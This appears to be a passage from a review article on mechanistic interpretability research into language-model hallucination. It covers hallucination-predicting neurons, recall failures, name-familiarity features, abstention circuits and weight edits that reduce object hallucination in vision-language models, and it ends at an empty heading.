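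Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer more rigorously. They trained a separate classifier for each of six subjects in each of five models with three to eight billion weights, then tested every classifier on every subject. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. The drop appeared in all five models. Transfer between law and science was a partial exception, with scores of about 0.7 in both directions.

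Much of this drop may come from changes in the task. Only the general-knowledge questions required the model to answer in its own words. The legal and science questions were multiple-choice, and in the other three sets the model had to pick a label, such as whether a financial statement was positive or whether some code had a security flaw. Choosing the wrong label is an error, but it is very different from inventing a court case.

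Labels also give a classifier a shortcut. Suppose a model often calls safe code vulnerable but rarely calls vulnerable code safe. Any neuron that is active when the model is about to answer "yes" will predict errors. In a task where most mistakes are a wrong "no", the same neuron will predict correct answers. This might explain why some transfers did much worse than guessing. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, though the test had only 66 questions.

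Vaddi and Vaddi also computed CETT without dividing by the layer's output. This probably matters little, because *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared CETT with simple activations in four models on medical questions, and the AUROCs nearly always differed by at most 0.003.

The medical results show another way a detector can look better than it is. Vankadaru and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, but they pooled four sets of questions with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got 75% of the questions wrong in one set and 7% in another. A detector could therefore score well on the pool by recognising which set a question came from. When they trained and tested the detector within a single set, its AUROC for PMC-LLaMA was only about 0.6 on the two sets that supplied most of the questions.

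Even the parts of a single citation seem to need different detectors. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's identifying code). In Qwen2.5-32B, probes trained on the model's activations to detect errors in one part of a citation had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part, but 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

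H-Neurons therefore predict false answers to short factual questions, often in datasets the classifier wasn't trained on. There is no good evidence that any single set of neurons predicts errors in every kind of task.

### Whether other neurons would do as well

An L1 penalty has a known weakness when several neurons behave alike. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activity, and their coefficients in the classifier must add up to 1. Coefficients of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all give the same L1 penalty. But if B is 2% more active in the training examples, a coefficient of 0.98 on B alone has the same effect with a smaller penalty, so A gets zero. With slightly different examples, B might get zero instead. Looking only at the result, someone would conclude that one neuron predicts hallucination and the other doesn't. An L2 penalty would split the coefficient almost evenly.

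Cavus and colleagues ran three checks for this in Gemma. They looked for close substitutes, which are neurons outside the selected set whose activity had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with that of a selected neuron. They repeated the selection on five random resamplings of the data and measured the overlap between the resulting sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. They also counted how many of the selected neurons would rank equally high under an L2 penalty.

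| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a close substitute | Average overlap between resamplings | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets, and the biomedical and Natural Questions sets had none in common.

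The selections weren't arbitrary, though, because the TriviaQA and biomedical sets shared four neurons, and two random sets of that size would almost never share even one. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in both sets, and again when the researchers searched MedGemma with biomedical questions. Testing this neuron by itself would be sensible, which Cavus and colleagues suggest but did not do.

Larger random sets show that the signal is spread across many neurons. In the medical models, the best-looking neurons beat random ones from the same layer mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference was gone by about 300. For BioMistral, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.808 for the best probe that Vankadaru and colleagues found. All 14,336 neurons in the layer gave only 0.769, presumably because the extra inputs made it easier for the classifier to fit noise.

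*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) found a similar pattern before the model had written any of its answer. The study ranked neurons by how much their activations at the end of the prompt differed when a false answer followed. In sets of several thousand, random neurons predicted false answers slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models tested. In small sets, selecting the neurons helped, especially on TriviaQA, where 16 selected neurons did better than a simple probe on the model's whole final vector. Neurons at the bottom of the ranking were almost useless, so the signal is spread across many neurons but not all of them.

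These results are compatible with Gao's comparison, in which random neurons did badly, because most of the sets in that comparison were tiny. H-Neurons are an efficient sample of the many neurons that carry a signal of hallucination. They are therefore convenient for building a detector, but they are poor evidence that hallucination is located in those particular neurons. Earlier edits to randomly chosen attention heads had raised the same doubt about whether truthfulness is located in particular heads.

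Better statistical methods can make the selection more stable. Chen and colleagues combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of their citation data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This left 30 to 224 of the 1.77 million neurons for each part of a citation. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the test. The procedure helps exclude neurons selected by chance, but other neurons may still work as well as the ones it selects.

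### Turning the neurons up and down

A neuron's activity can predict hallucination without causing it. To test whether the H-Neurons have a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3, where 0 switches the neurons off. They suspected that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects it to have one.

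They tested compliance in four ways: questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes cats have feathers; passages containing false claims; users who object to a correct answer; and harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Compliance generally rose as the factor increased and fell when the neurons were switched off. The effect was smaller in the larger models, and in some cases compliance dipped partway through the range or fell at high factors.

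The tests support a link between the neurons and compliance, since random disturbance would be unlikely to push behaviour in opposite directions when the scaling factor goes up and down. But they are indirect evidence about hallucination, because only the false-premise questions come close to measuring it. In the test with misleading passages, the model counted as over-compliant when it answered from the passage, which is what many users would want. Gao and colleagues also don't report scaling random neurons for comparison. They conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough, and that a practical method would have to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

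The two follow-up studies looked at answers to questions instead of compliance.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models scaled | Six, with 4 to 70 billion weights | Three, with 3 to 8 billion | Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B |
| Questions | Four tests of compliance | One open-ended set, five with fixed options | Open-ended factual questions |
| What they counted | Compliant responses | Wrong answers | Correct answers, with refusals as wrong |
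| Random neurons scaled for comparison | None described | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of switching H-Neurons off | Less compliance in general | 0.19 points more hallucination (p = 0.316) | 2.4 points less accuracy in Gemma |

Vaddi and Vaddi switched off each subject's own H-Neurons and asked 200 new questions per subject. The hallucination rate changed by 0.0019, which is about seven answers in 3,600. A difference that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activity had no significant effect either.

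This is a fair test of whether the neurons make a model choose wrong options, but a weaker test of over-compliance, because a multiple-choice question leaves little room to say "I don't know". Five of the six sets could hardly have shown an effect on the model's willingness to answer.

Cavus and colleagues used open-ended questions, which a model can decline to answer. Switching off Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. But the judge counted refusals as wrong, so this drop doesn't show whether the model hallucinated more or less. Suppose Gemma originally gave 496 correct answers and 504 false ones to 1,000 questions, and then gave 472 correct answers with the neurons off. If the other 528 responses were all false answers, it hallucinated 24 more times than before. If 228 of them were refusals, it hallucinated 204 fewer times.

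The fall in accuracy does show that switching these neurons off didn't uncover many correct answers that they had been suppressing, since that would have raised accuracy.

Cavus and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as confirmation that the H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Their figures support this only weakly. Switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced accuracy to 48.2%, a fall more than half as large. The significance test compared switching off the H-Neurons with no intervention, so it doesn't show that the remaining one-point difference is real. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If their activity controlled how often the model gives false answers, raising and lowering it should have had opposite effects on accuracy, unless refusals hid the difference.

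Steering in the medical models gave another null result. Vankadaru and colleagues changed the activity of the most predictive neurons in one layer, and separately pushed activations along the average difference between false and correct answers. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, none of the targeted changes did significantly better than the controls, and stronger steering didn't help. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinations, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. These questions also had fixed answer options.

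The most encouraging result comes from citations. When Chen and colleagues switched off the neurons they had selected for titles, the share of correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8%. Switching off the neurons selected for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Accuracy barely changed for DOIs and fell for years and venues. These results are more direct evidence than the compliance tests because an invented reference is clearly a hallucination.

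The experiment was also small, with about 100 references in each condition, so the gain in titles amounts to six or seven references. Switching off random neurons reduced correct titles to 59.9%, a surprisingly large drop given that the researchers switched off at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons. Perhaps small disturbances can change which papers the model cites. Switching off the selected neurons worked better than switching off random ones for four of the five parts of a citation, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.062). Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but the researchers didn't amplify random neurons for comparison.

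The evidence that H-Neurons have a causal effect on compliance is fairly good, but the evidence that they have one on hallucination is weak. Researchers could test this better by asking open-ended questions and counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. They could also scale random neurons and, as Cavus and colleagues propose, the close substitutes. If the substitutes had the same effect as the H-Neurons, the H-Neurons could cause hallucination without being the only neurons that do.

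### Writing the change into the weights

Researchers made all these changes to activations while the models ran, but anyone with access to the weights could make the scaling permanent. For a neuron with activation a and outgoing weights w,

(αa) · w = a · (αw)

Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by α therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying its activation by α on every text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron has 4,096 outgoing weights, so scaling nine neurons would change about 37,000 of the model's eight billion weights. The edit would take a moment and require no gradient descent or list of right answers.

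A permanent change would also apply to every subject at once. Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing neurons chosen for one subject might increase errors in another, because a few of their classifiers gave reversed predictions when transferred between subjects. In their own scaling tests, they found neither this harm nor any benefit. Applying a permanent change is easy, but nobody has yet found a set of neurons and a scaling factor that reliably reduce a model's hallucinations while preserving its correct answers.

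## How does a model come to answer when it should say it does not know?

The search for H-Neurons started from a correlation between neuron activity and false answers. It didn't explain how a model gets from a question it can't answer to a confident falsehood. Other researchers have tried to trace the steps in between, first by looking for where the recall of a fact goes wrong, and later by studying why a model that has failed to recall a fact doesn't say it doesn't know.

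### Where recall breaks down

In the account of recall described earlier, early MLP layers add a subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token, and attention later extracts the right one. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked which of these steps fails when a model is wrong. They gave three models about 80,000 factual sentences to complete. For example, one model completed "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December".

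To sort the errors, they applied the model's final scoring step, which ranks every token in the vocabulary, to the output of each MLP layer at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it, and called this an extraction failure. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment failure.

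| Model | Sentences completed wrongly | Enrichment failures, share of errors | Extraction failures, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J | 73% | 67% | 33% |

The cut-off is loose. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and the model has 32 layers. If the rankings were random and unrelated between layers, the right answer would still reach the top 1% in at least one layer about 28% of the time. Some of the extraction failures may therefore be cases where the model had retrieved very little.

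A version of causal tracing supported the distinction. Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject until the model shifted towards the right answer, then swapped the outputs of single layers between the noisy run and the original one. Early MLP layers at the subject had the most effect on enrichment failures, and late attention layers just before the answer had the most effect on extraction failures. The noise failed to correct 86% of enrichment failures but only 45% of extraction failures, as we would expect if the right answer was already close to the top in extraction failures. The entropy results fit less well. The researchers write that models were less certain in enrichment failures, but they report higher entropy, which means less certainty, for extraction failures (4.76, compared with 4.54 for enrichment).

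They then used the diagnosis to fine-tune each model on questions it had got wrong, adding terms to the training objective that rewarded chosen MLP layers for promoting the right answer and chosen attention layers for promoting it over the wrong one. Llama 2 then answered 47.6% of reworded Natural Questions correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it kept more of its original correct answers (95.5% against 82.3%). Showing that the choice of layers mattered would require a comparison with the same training aimed at other layers.

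This work helps explain why a model fails to give the right answer, but not why it answers instead of saying it doesn't know, because the researchers counted only right and wrong completions and had no category for abstention.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model can tell whether it knows about something. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an activation vector x as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands:

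x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant vector. Most of the strengths are zero for any one token.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that, in all four categories, were active on most known names and few unknown ones, or the reverse. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

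Adding the unknown-name feature to the activations of the smaller chat model made it abstain on nearly every question about an unknown name, and could also make it abstain about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstention slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, instead of abstaining. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma features came from the base model, so chat training seems to have used a distinction that was already there.

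Steering also affected recall. Attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, so the feature may interfere with finding an answer as well as encouraging the model to abstain.

Ferrando and colleagues also made a permanent change to the weights. If d is the unknown-name direction, with a length of 1, they replaced every matrix W that writes to the model's main vector with

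W_new = W − d dᵀW

If the original matrix produces (3, 4) and the unknown-name direction d is (1, 0), the edited matrix produces (0, 4). No part of the edited model can write in that direction, so the smaller Gemma model declined to answer much less often.

This edit changes the weights and has a large effect, but it makes hallucination more likely. Making hallucination less likely is harder, because writing the unknown-name direction permanently into the model would push it to abstain about known names too. A useful edit would have to strengthen that direction only where the model lacks the answer.

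### Abstaining by default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how recognition might control whether a model abstains. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate its MLP layers, then drew attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

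The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, though no well-known sportsman has that name. In chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave it a plain sentence to complete instead, it wrote that he plays pickleball.

The graph for the chat reply had two competing paths. Features for sport pushed the model to name a sport, and a group of "can't answer" features opposed them. The chat format appeared to switch on this second group whatever the question was. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it, and together they outweighed the sport features, so the model declined to answer.

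The same default applied to Michael Jordan, but features for Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". On this account, a chat model abstains by default unless something it recognises switches the default off, so it doesn't need to detect its own ignorance.

The default can also be switched off by mistake. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, it declined to answer. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan.

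An example with invented numbers shows how partial recognition could lead to a false answer. Suppose abstention starts with 4 points by default, and recognition takes some of them away. The model then either abstains or gives its best available answer, whichever has more points.

| Name | Removed by recognition | Left for abstention | Best available answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 4 | Some sport: 2 | Abstains |
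| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | Basketball: 6 | Correct answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | 3 | 1 | A famous paper in his field: 2 | False answer |

The guess about Karpathy's paper is no stronger than the guess about Batkin's sport. The model recognises Karpathy's name, so it gives its guess instead of saying it does not know, even though the question is about his papers.

Several interventions supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Claude hallucinate about Batson and name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess, for Batkin. Suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer about Karpathy. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

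But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline to answer questions about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Testing the features at their normal strength

A very strong intervention can change a model's behaviour through routes that it doesn't normally use. Ferrando's steering has this problem as well, because the added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector it changed. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested Ferrando's two features at strengths that occur in ordinary text. They paired questions about unknown and known names, copied a feature's value from the first question to the second, and measured

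installation = (abstention after copying − abstention before) / (natural difference in abstention)

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known names. If copying the feature raises the rate for known names to 15%, the installation score is 5/50, or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole difference.

In the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, copying either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference. The unknown-name feature had its large effect only when the researchers pushed it well beyond its usual range. A direction for a different kind of refusal worked at natural strength, so the test can detect real effects.

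This doesn't rule out that models use familiarity, because one feature may capture only part of it. Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value for an unknown name strongly affected abstention, but copying in the value for a known name did little to stop the model abstaining. In Gemma, the known-name value had a stronger effect and the unknown-name value had a weak one. Llama's result could mean that several parts of the model carry the same signal, so removing it from one part leaves it in the others.

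Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even larger gap between detecting invented names and preventing false answers. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier reading the model's activations perfectly separated invented places and things from real ones. But when they steered the model along the average difference between the two groups' activations, it invented more answers. Boosting a feature that responded to unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, didn't make the model abstain more.

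A direction based on the words that begin each kind of reply was more successful. It raised the scores of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and lowered those of confident ones such as "The". This reduced false answers about invented things from about 70% to 40% without making the model abstain on any of the 50 questions about real things. Combining this direction with one that promotes refusals worked better on a separate test. There, the model abstained on 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names. It wrongly abstained on one in 55 questions about real things (1.8%).

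Replications in other models have also given mixed results. In one that Che and Li describe, using a Qwen model, steering a single feature didn't improve calibration, and removing several features increased hallucination. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a Polish-language follow-up, found that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it. It also warns that a system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar would be less useful to people who ask about obscure subjects.

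Not all models abstain by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a range of models on their knowledge of particular people. Many abstained more often on little-known names, but one group always produced a confident biography. The default that Anthropic found in Claude probably depends on how a developer trains the chat model.

### The commit-abstain circuit

An unfamiliar name is only one reason to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied three other situations: questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events; questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer; and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing. They mixed these with an equal number of answerable questions and tested ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with 3 to 14 billion weights.

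They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. From real replies, they compiled a list of 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient". They treated every other token as the start of an answer and calculated

margin = (highest score of any answer token) − (highest score of any abstention token)

A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. This matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

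The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these models contain information about whether a question is answerable but fail to use it.

To find the parts responsible, they attached a gate to each of the most promising attention heads and MLP layers. A gate multiplies the part's output by a number between 0 and 1. They left the weights unchanged and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with added pressure to close every gate and once with added pressure to open every gate. They called a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under the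 pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under the pressure to open.

The resulting circuits contained between 16 and 64 parts, typically about 5% of a model's heads and MLP layers. Adding up only these parts' contributions gave a margin with the right sign in 88% of cases on average. The parts that promote committing to an answer tended to come earlier in all ten models, though in most the difference was modest. The researchers suggest that support for answering builds up through the model and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

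The labels can mislead, however. Suppose a part adds nothing to the margin on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones. This part helps the model abstain when it should, but training would keep its gate open, so the method would label it "commitment-promoting". The paper gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a part adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. This part always pushes the model towards answering, but the method labels it "abstention-promoting".

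This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts made models answer more, a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. On average, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions and from answering to abstaining on 3.4%. They also became worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Their AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 after removing random parts. Some of the commitment-promoting parts may well have been helping the models abstain.

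Strengthening the parts gave results that fit the labels better. The table shows the ten models' averages when the researchers tripled the parts' outputs.

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Abstention-promoting parts tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| Commitment-promoting parts tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% |

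Neither change made the models much better or worse at deciding when to answer. Strengthening the parts that promote abstention prevented about ten false answers per 100 unanswerable questions, but it also prevented about ten replies per 100 answerable ones. The study measured whether models answered, so it doesn't show how many of those lost replies would have been correct.

At much greater strengths, the commitment-promoting parts nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but the abstention-promoting parts couldn't eliminate answers to unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues see this as evidence that the corrective signal is too weak. Another possibility is that multiplying a part's output by 100 or 1,000 disrupts the model so badly that it produces nonsense, which would count as answering because any token outside the list of 17 counts as the start of an answer.

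The circuit was more useful as input to a small separate network, which the researchers trained to decide from the parts' contributions whether the model should answer. This network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone and about 69% for a similar network given the contributions of random parts. The model abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. The figures imply that it still answered about 25% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, so most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable ones.

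The method also worked in two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, where the separate network improved decisions on two new sets of questions by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Both are still far smaller than the largest open models.

### Hallucinations that these accounts leave out

Name recognition can't explain Llama's mistake about Greenland's national animal, because "Greenland" was equally familiar under both prompts and the model had the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions from the commit-abstain study, so it doesn't cover this mistake. An extraction failure is a better candidate, but Yu's team didn't study how changing the prompt can cause one.

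A model may also have more than one route to abstention. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Steering along one of them also affected abstention for the other reasons, so the routes seem to be connected. An edit meant to stop a model inventing biographies might therefore also affect how it handles dangerous requests.

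Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that may apply more broadly than those for name recognition. In an older Gemma chat model with two billion weights, it was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its strength just before the model replied predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The researchers tested this only on questions about films, cities and songs. Predicting wrong answers also doesn't show that the feature affects them.

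### How much the tracing explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure covers every behaviour they studied, including poetry and arithmetic, so it isn't the share of hallucinations they could explain. They also chose the published examples from their successes.

A joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations reports that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings about attribution graphs, mostly in small open models. The review also describes two limits that matter for hallucination. Each graph shows how a model handled one prompt, so working out a general rule takes many related prompts. A graph also shows why a model did one thing but not why it failed to do another, and explaining a hallucination means explaining why the model failed to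 abstain.

Most of these accounts describe activations. The features in Claude belong to a separate network that imitates the model, and even a perfect graph of them wouldn't show which of Claude's own weights to change. The commit-abstain circuit comes closer to locating weights because its parts are the model's own attention heads and MLP layers, but those parts are large. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11 of the circuit's 34 parts are whole MLP layers with about 176 million weights each. The circuit is only 3% of the model's parts but contains about two billion weights, a quarter of the total.

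Multiplying the output weights of the abstention-promoting parts by three would make the tripling permanent. As with H-Neurons, the edit would be easy, but on the evidence so far it would add about one unnecessary abstention for every false answer it removed. Developers can also train a model to abstain without locating any of these parts.

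## Can a change to the weights make a model hallucinate less across the board?

Several methods published in 2026 change a model's weights to reduce a whole class of hallucinations without anyone supplying the right answer to each question. The most direct ones calculate an edit from the model's activations and apply it in one step. Others train the model, which can work without anyone looking inside it.

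### Removing a "hallucination subspace"

Vision-language models take images as well as text. When one describes a photo of a bedroom, it may mention a chair that isn't there, because chairs and beds often appear together. Researchers call this object hallucination. Three recent papers edit a model's weights to reduce it: *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2026).

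All three use pairs of captions for the same image, one true and one with invented objects. The model processes the image with each caption, and the researchers average its activations in each layer. In the simplest version, they then subtract the average for the true caption from the average for the false one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have three entries. For the bedroom, the true caption gives (1, 5, 2) and the false one gives (3, 5, 2.2), so the difference is (2, 0, 0.2). For a photo of a kitchen, the true caption gives (0, 1, 4) and a caption with an invented toaster gives (2, 1, 3.8), so the difference is (2, 0, −0.2). Subtracting removes most of what is specific to each room, and the two differences share the direction (1, 0, 0).

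With thousands of images, the differences don't line up so neatly. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the few perpendicular directions that account for most of them, and these directions span the "hallucination subspace". If the columns of V are these directions, each with a length of 1, the edit is

W_new = W − V Vᵀ W

This is the same kind of edit that Ferrando's team made with the unfamiliar-name direction, but it uses several directions at once, and the researchers choose them in the hope of making false statements less likely, not more.

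The edit can also remove true content. In the example, the true caption for the bedroom has a 1 in the first position, and the edit deletes this too. Akl and colleagues show this happening with Nullu, an earlier method that applies the full projection in every layer it edits. The edited model no longer mentioned an invented chair, but it also left out the real bed.

The 2026 methods try to avoid this in different ways. Akl and colleagues vary the strength of the edit from layer to layer:

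W_new = W − s · V Vᵀ W

If s is 0.6, the false bedroom caption's (3, 5, 2.2) becomes (1.2, 5, 2.2) instead of (0, 5, 2.2). The method sets s by comparing how each layer distributes its attention for true and false captions. A layer gets a stronger edit if the two distributions are similar, on the reasoning that it isn't distinguishing true captions from false ones.

Zhu and colleagues find the directions differently. They remove from the false-caption activations everything they can reconstruct from the true-caption ones, and treat the remainder as hallucination. They then edit only the rows of the weight matrix that align most closely with the resulting directions, up to 6,000 rows in each edited layer. Compared with editing every row, this reduced the amount of change by 37% in one model and 42% in another.

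Lee and colleagues question the captions themselves. Someone else wrote them, so the activations show how a model reads a false caption, not how it comes to write one. In their test, an edit based only on such captions barely changed the gap between the scores of the true and false words in most of the captions the model wrote itself. Their method, DARE, therefore adds directions from the model's own writing, taken from how its activations change over the last three tokens up to an invented object. It also uses pairs of photos that are identical except for an object removed from one of them.

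### How much these edits achieve

The usual test, CHAIR, compares the objects a model mentions in detailed descriptions of photos with a list of those present. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, before and after editing.

| Model | Akl and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 → 13.8 | 20.4 → 12.8 | 24.3 → 14.9 |
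| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 → 16.8 | 32.4 → 19.4 | 35.9 → 22.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 → 15.4 | 22.9 → 14.0 | 25.0 → 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 6.0 | not reported | 36.4 → 33.2 |

On the first three models, which date from 2023, the edits reduced the number of faulty captions by 32% to 48%, based on the caption results Akl and colleagues report. This is less than the 61.8% average reduction they claim.

DARE helped the newer models less, reducing the number of faulty captions by only 6% to 9% in four models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families. The improvement was larger when Lee and colleagues counted individual objects. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 8.4% to 6.5%. The unedited Qwen model scored 8.4% in one study and 36.4% in the other, perhaps because the captions differed in length, so scores can be compared reliably only within a study.

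The edits need no training, and the edited model has the same number of weights and does the same calculations as before. Zhu and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per description for the edited model, compared with 3.1 for the original and between 6.5 and 23.5 for three methods that intervene while the model writes.

These edits are also sensitive to their settings. When Akl and colleagues removed two directions from LLaVA-1.5, 20.2% of captions were still faulty, almost the same as before. Removing five lowered the figure to 13.8%, but removing ten gave 17.0%. They used five directions for LLaVA, 20 for MiniGPT-4 and 32 for mPLUG-Owl2. Because they compared settings on the same benchmark they report, some of the improvement may not carry over to other images.

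Zhu and colleagues' results on other tests suggest that this is a real problem. Their edit reduced LLaVA's faulty captions by 37% on CHAIR, but on AMBER, another test of image descriptions, its hallucination rate fell only from 26.4% to 25.1%. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about images on a scale of 0 to 6, LLaVA's average grade dropped from 2.26 to 1.57, and MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate rose from 71% to 79%. Other results were better. For example, GPT-4V rated the edited LLaVA's answers on a different set of images as more accurate and more detailed.

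These results give little evidence about where object hallucination is located. Akl and colleagues describe the middle layers as the most robust in one part of their paper and as the most prone to hallucination in another. Zhu and colleagues found that editing 1,000 rows per layer worked nearly as well as editing 5,000 (14.5% of captions were faulty, compared with 13.1%), and concluded that hallucination is concentrated in a small subset of the weights. They don't describe a comparison with randomly chosen rows, which would be the obvious one to make because random neurons and attention heads did surprisingly well in earlier experiments.

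### Why images are an easier target

A model describing a photo can find the answer in the image, so it doesn't need to have learned whether this particular bedroom has a chair. Lee and colleagues found that even when a model was reading a false caption, the true word was often among its five highest-scoring tokens, so a small adjustment may be enough to change the outcome. But if a model has never encountered someone's birthday, no direction in its activations will supply the date.

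Many of the errors also come from the same tendency to add objects that usually go with a scene, and one edit can weaken that tendency across different objects. False answers to factual questions have more varied causes, and detectors trained on one kind of false answer often failed on another.

A caption can also leave out an object and still be good, and CHAIR doesn't penalize the omission. But a model asked "What is the national animal of Greenland?" has to name an animal or abstain, and abstaining loses a correct answer if the model knew it.

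### Invented software packages

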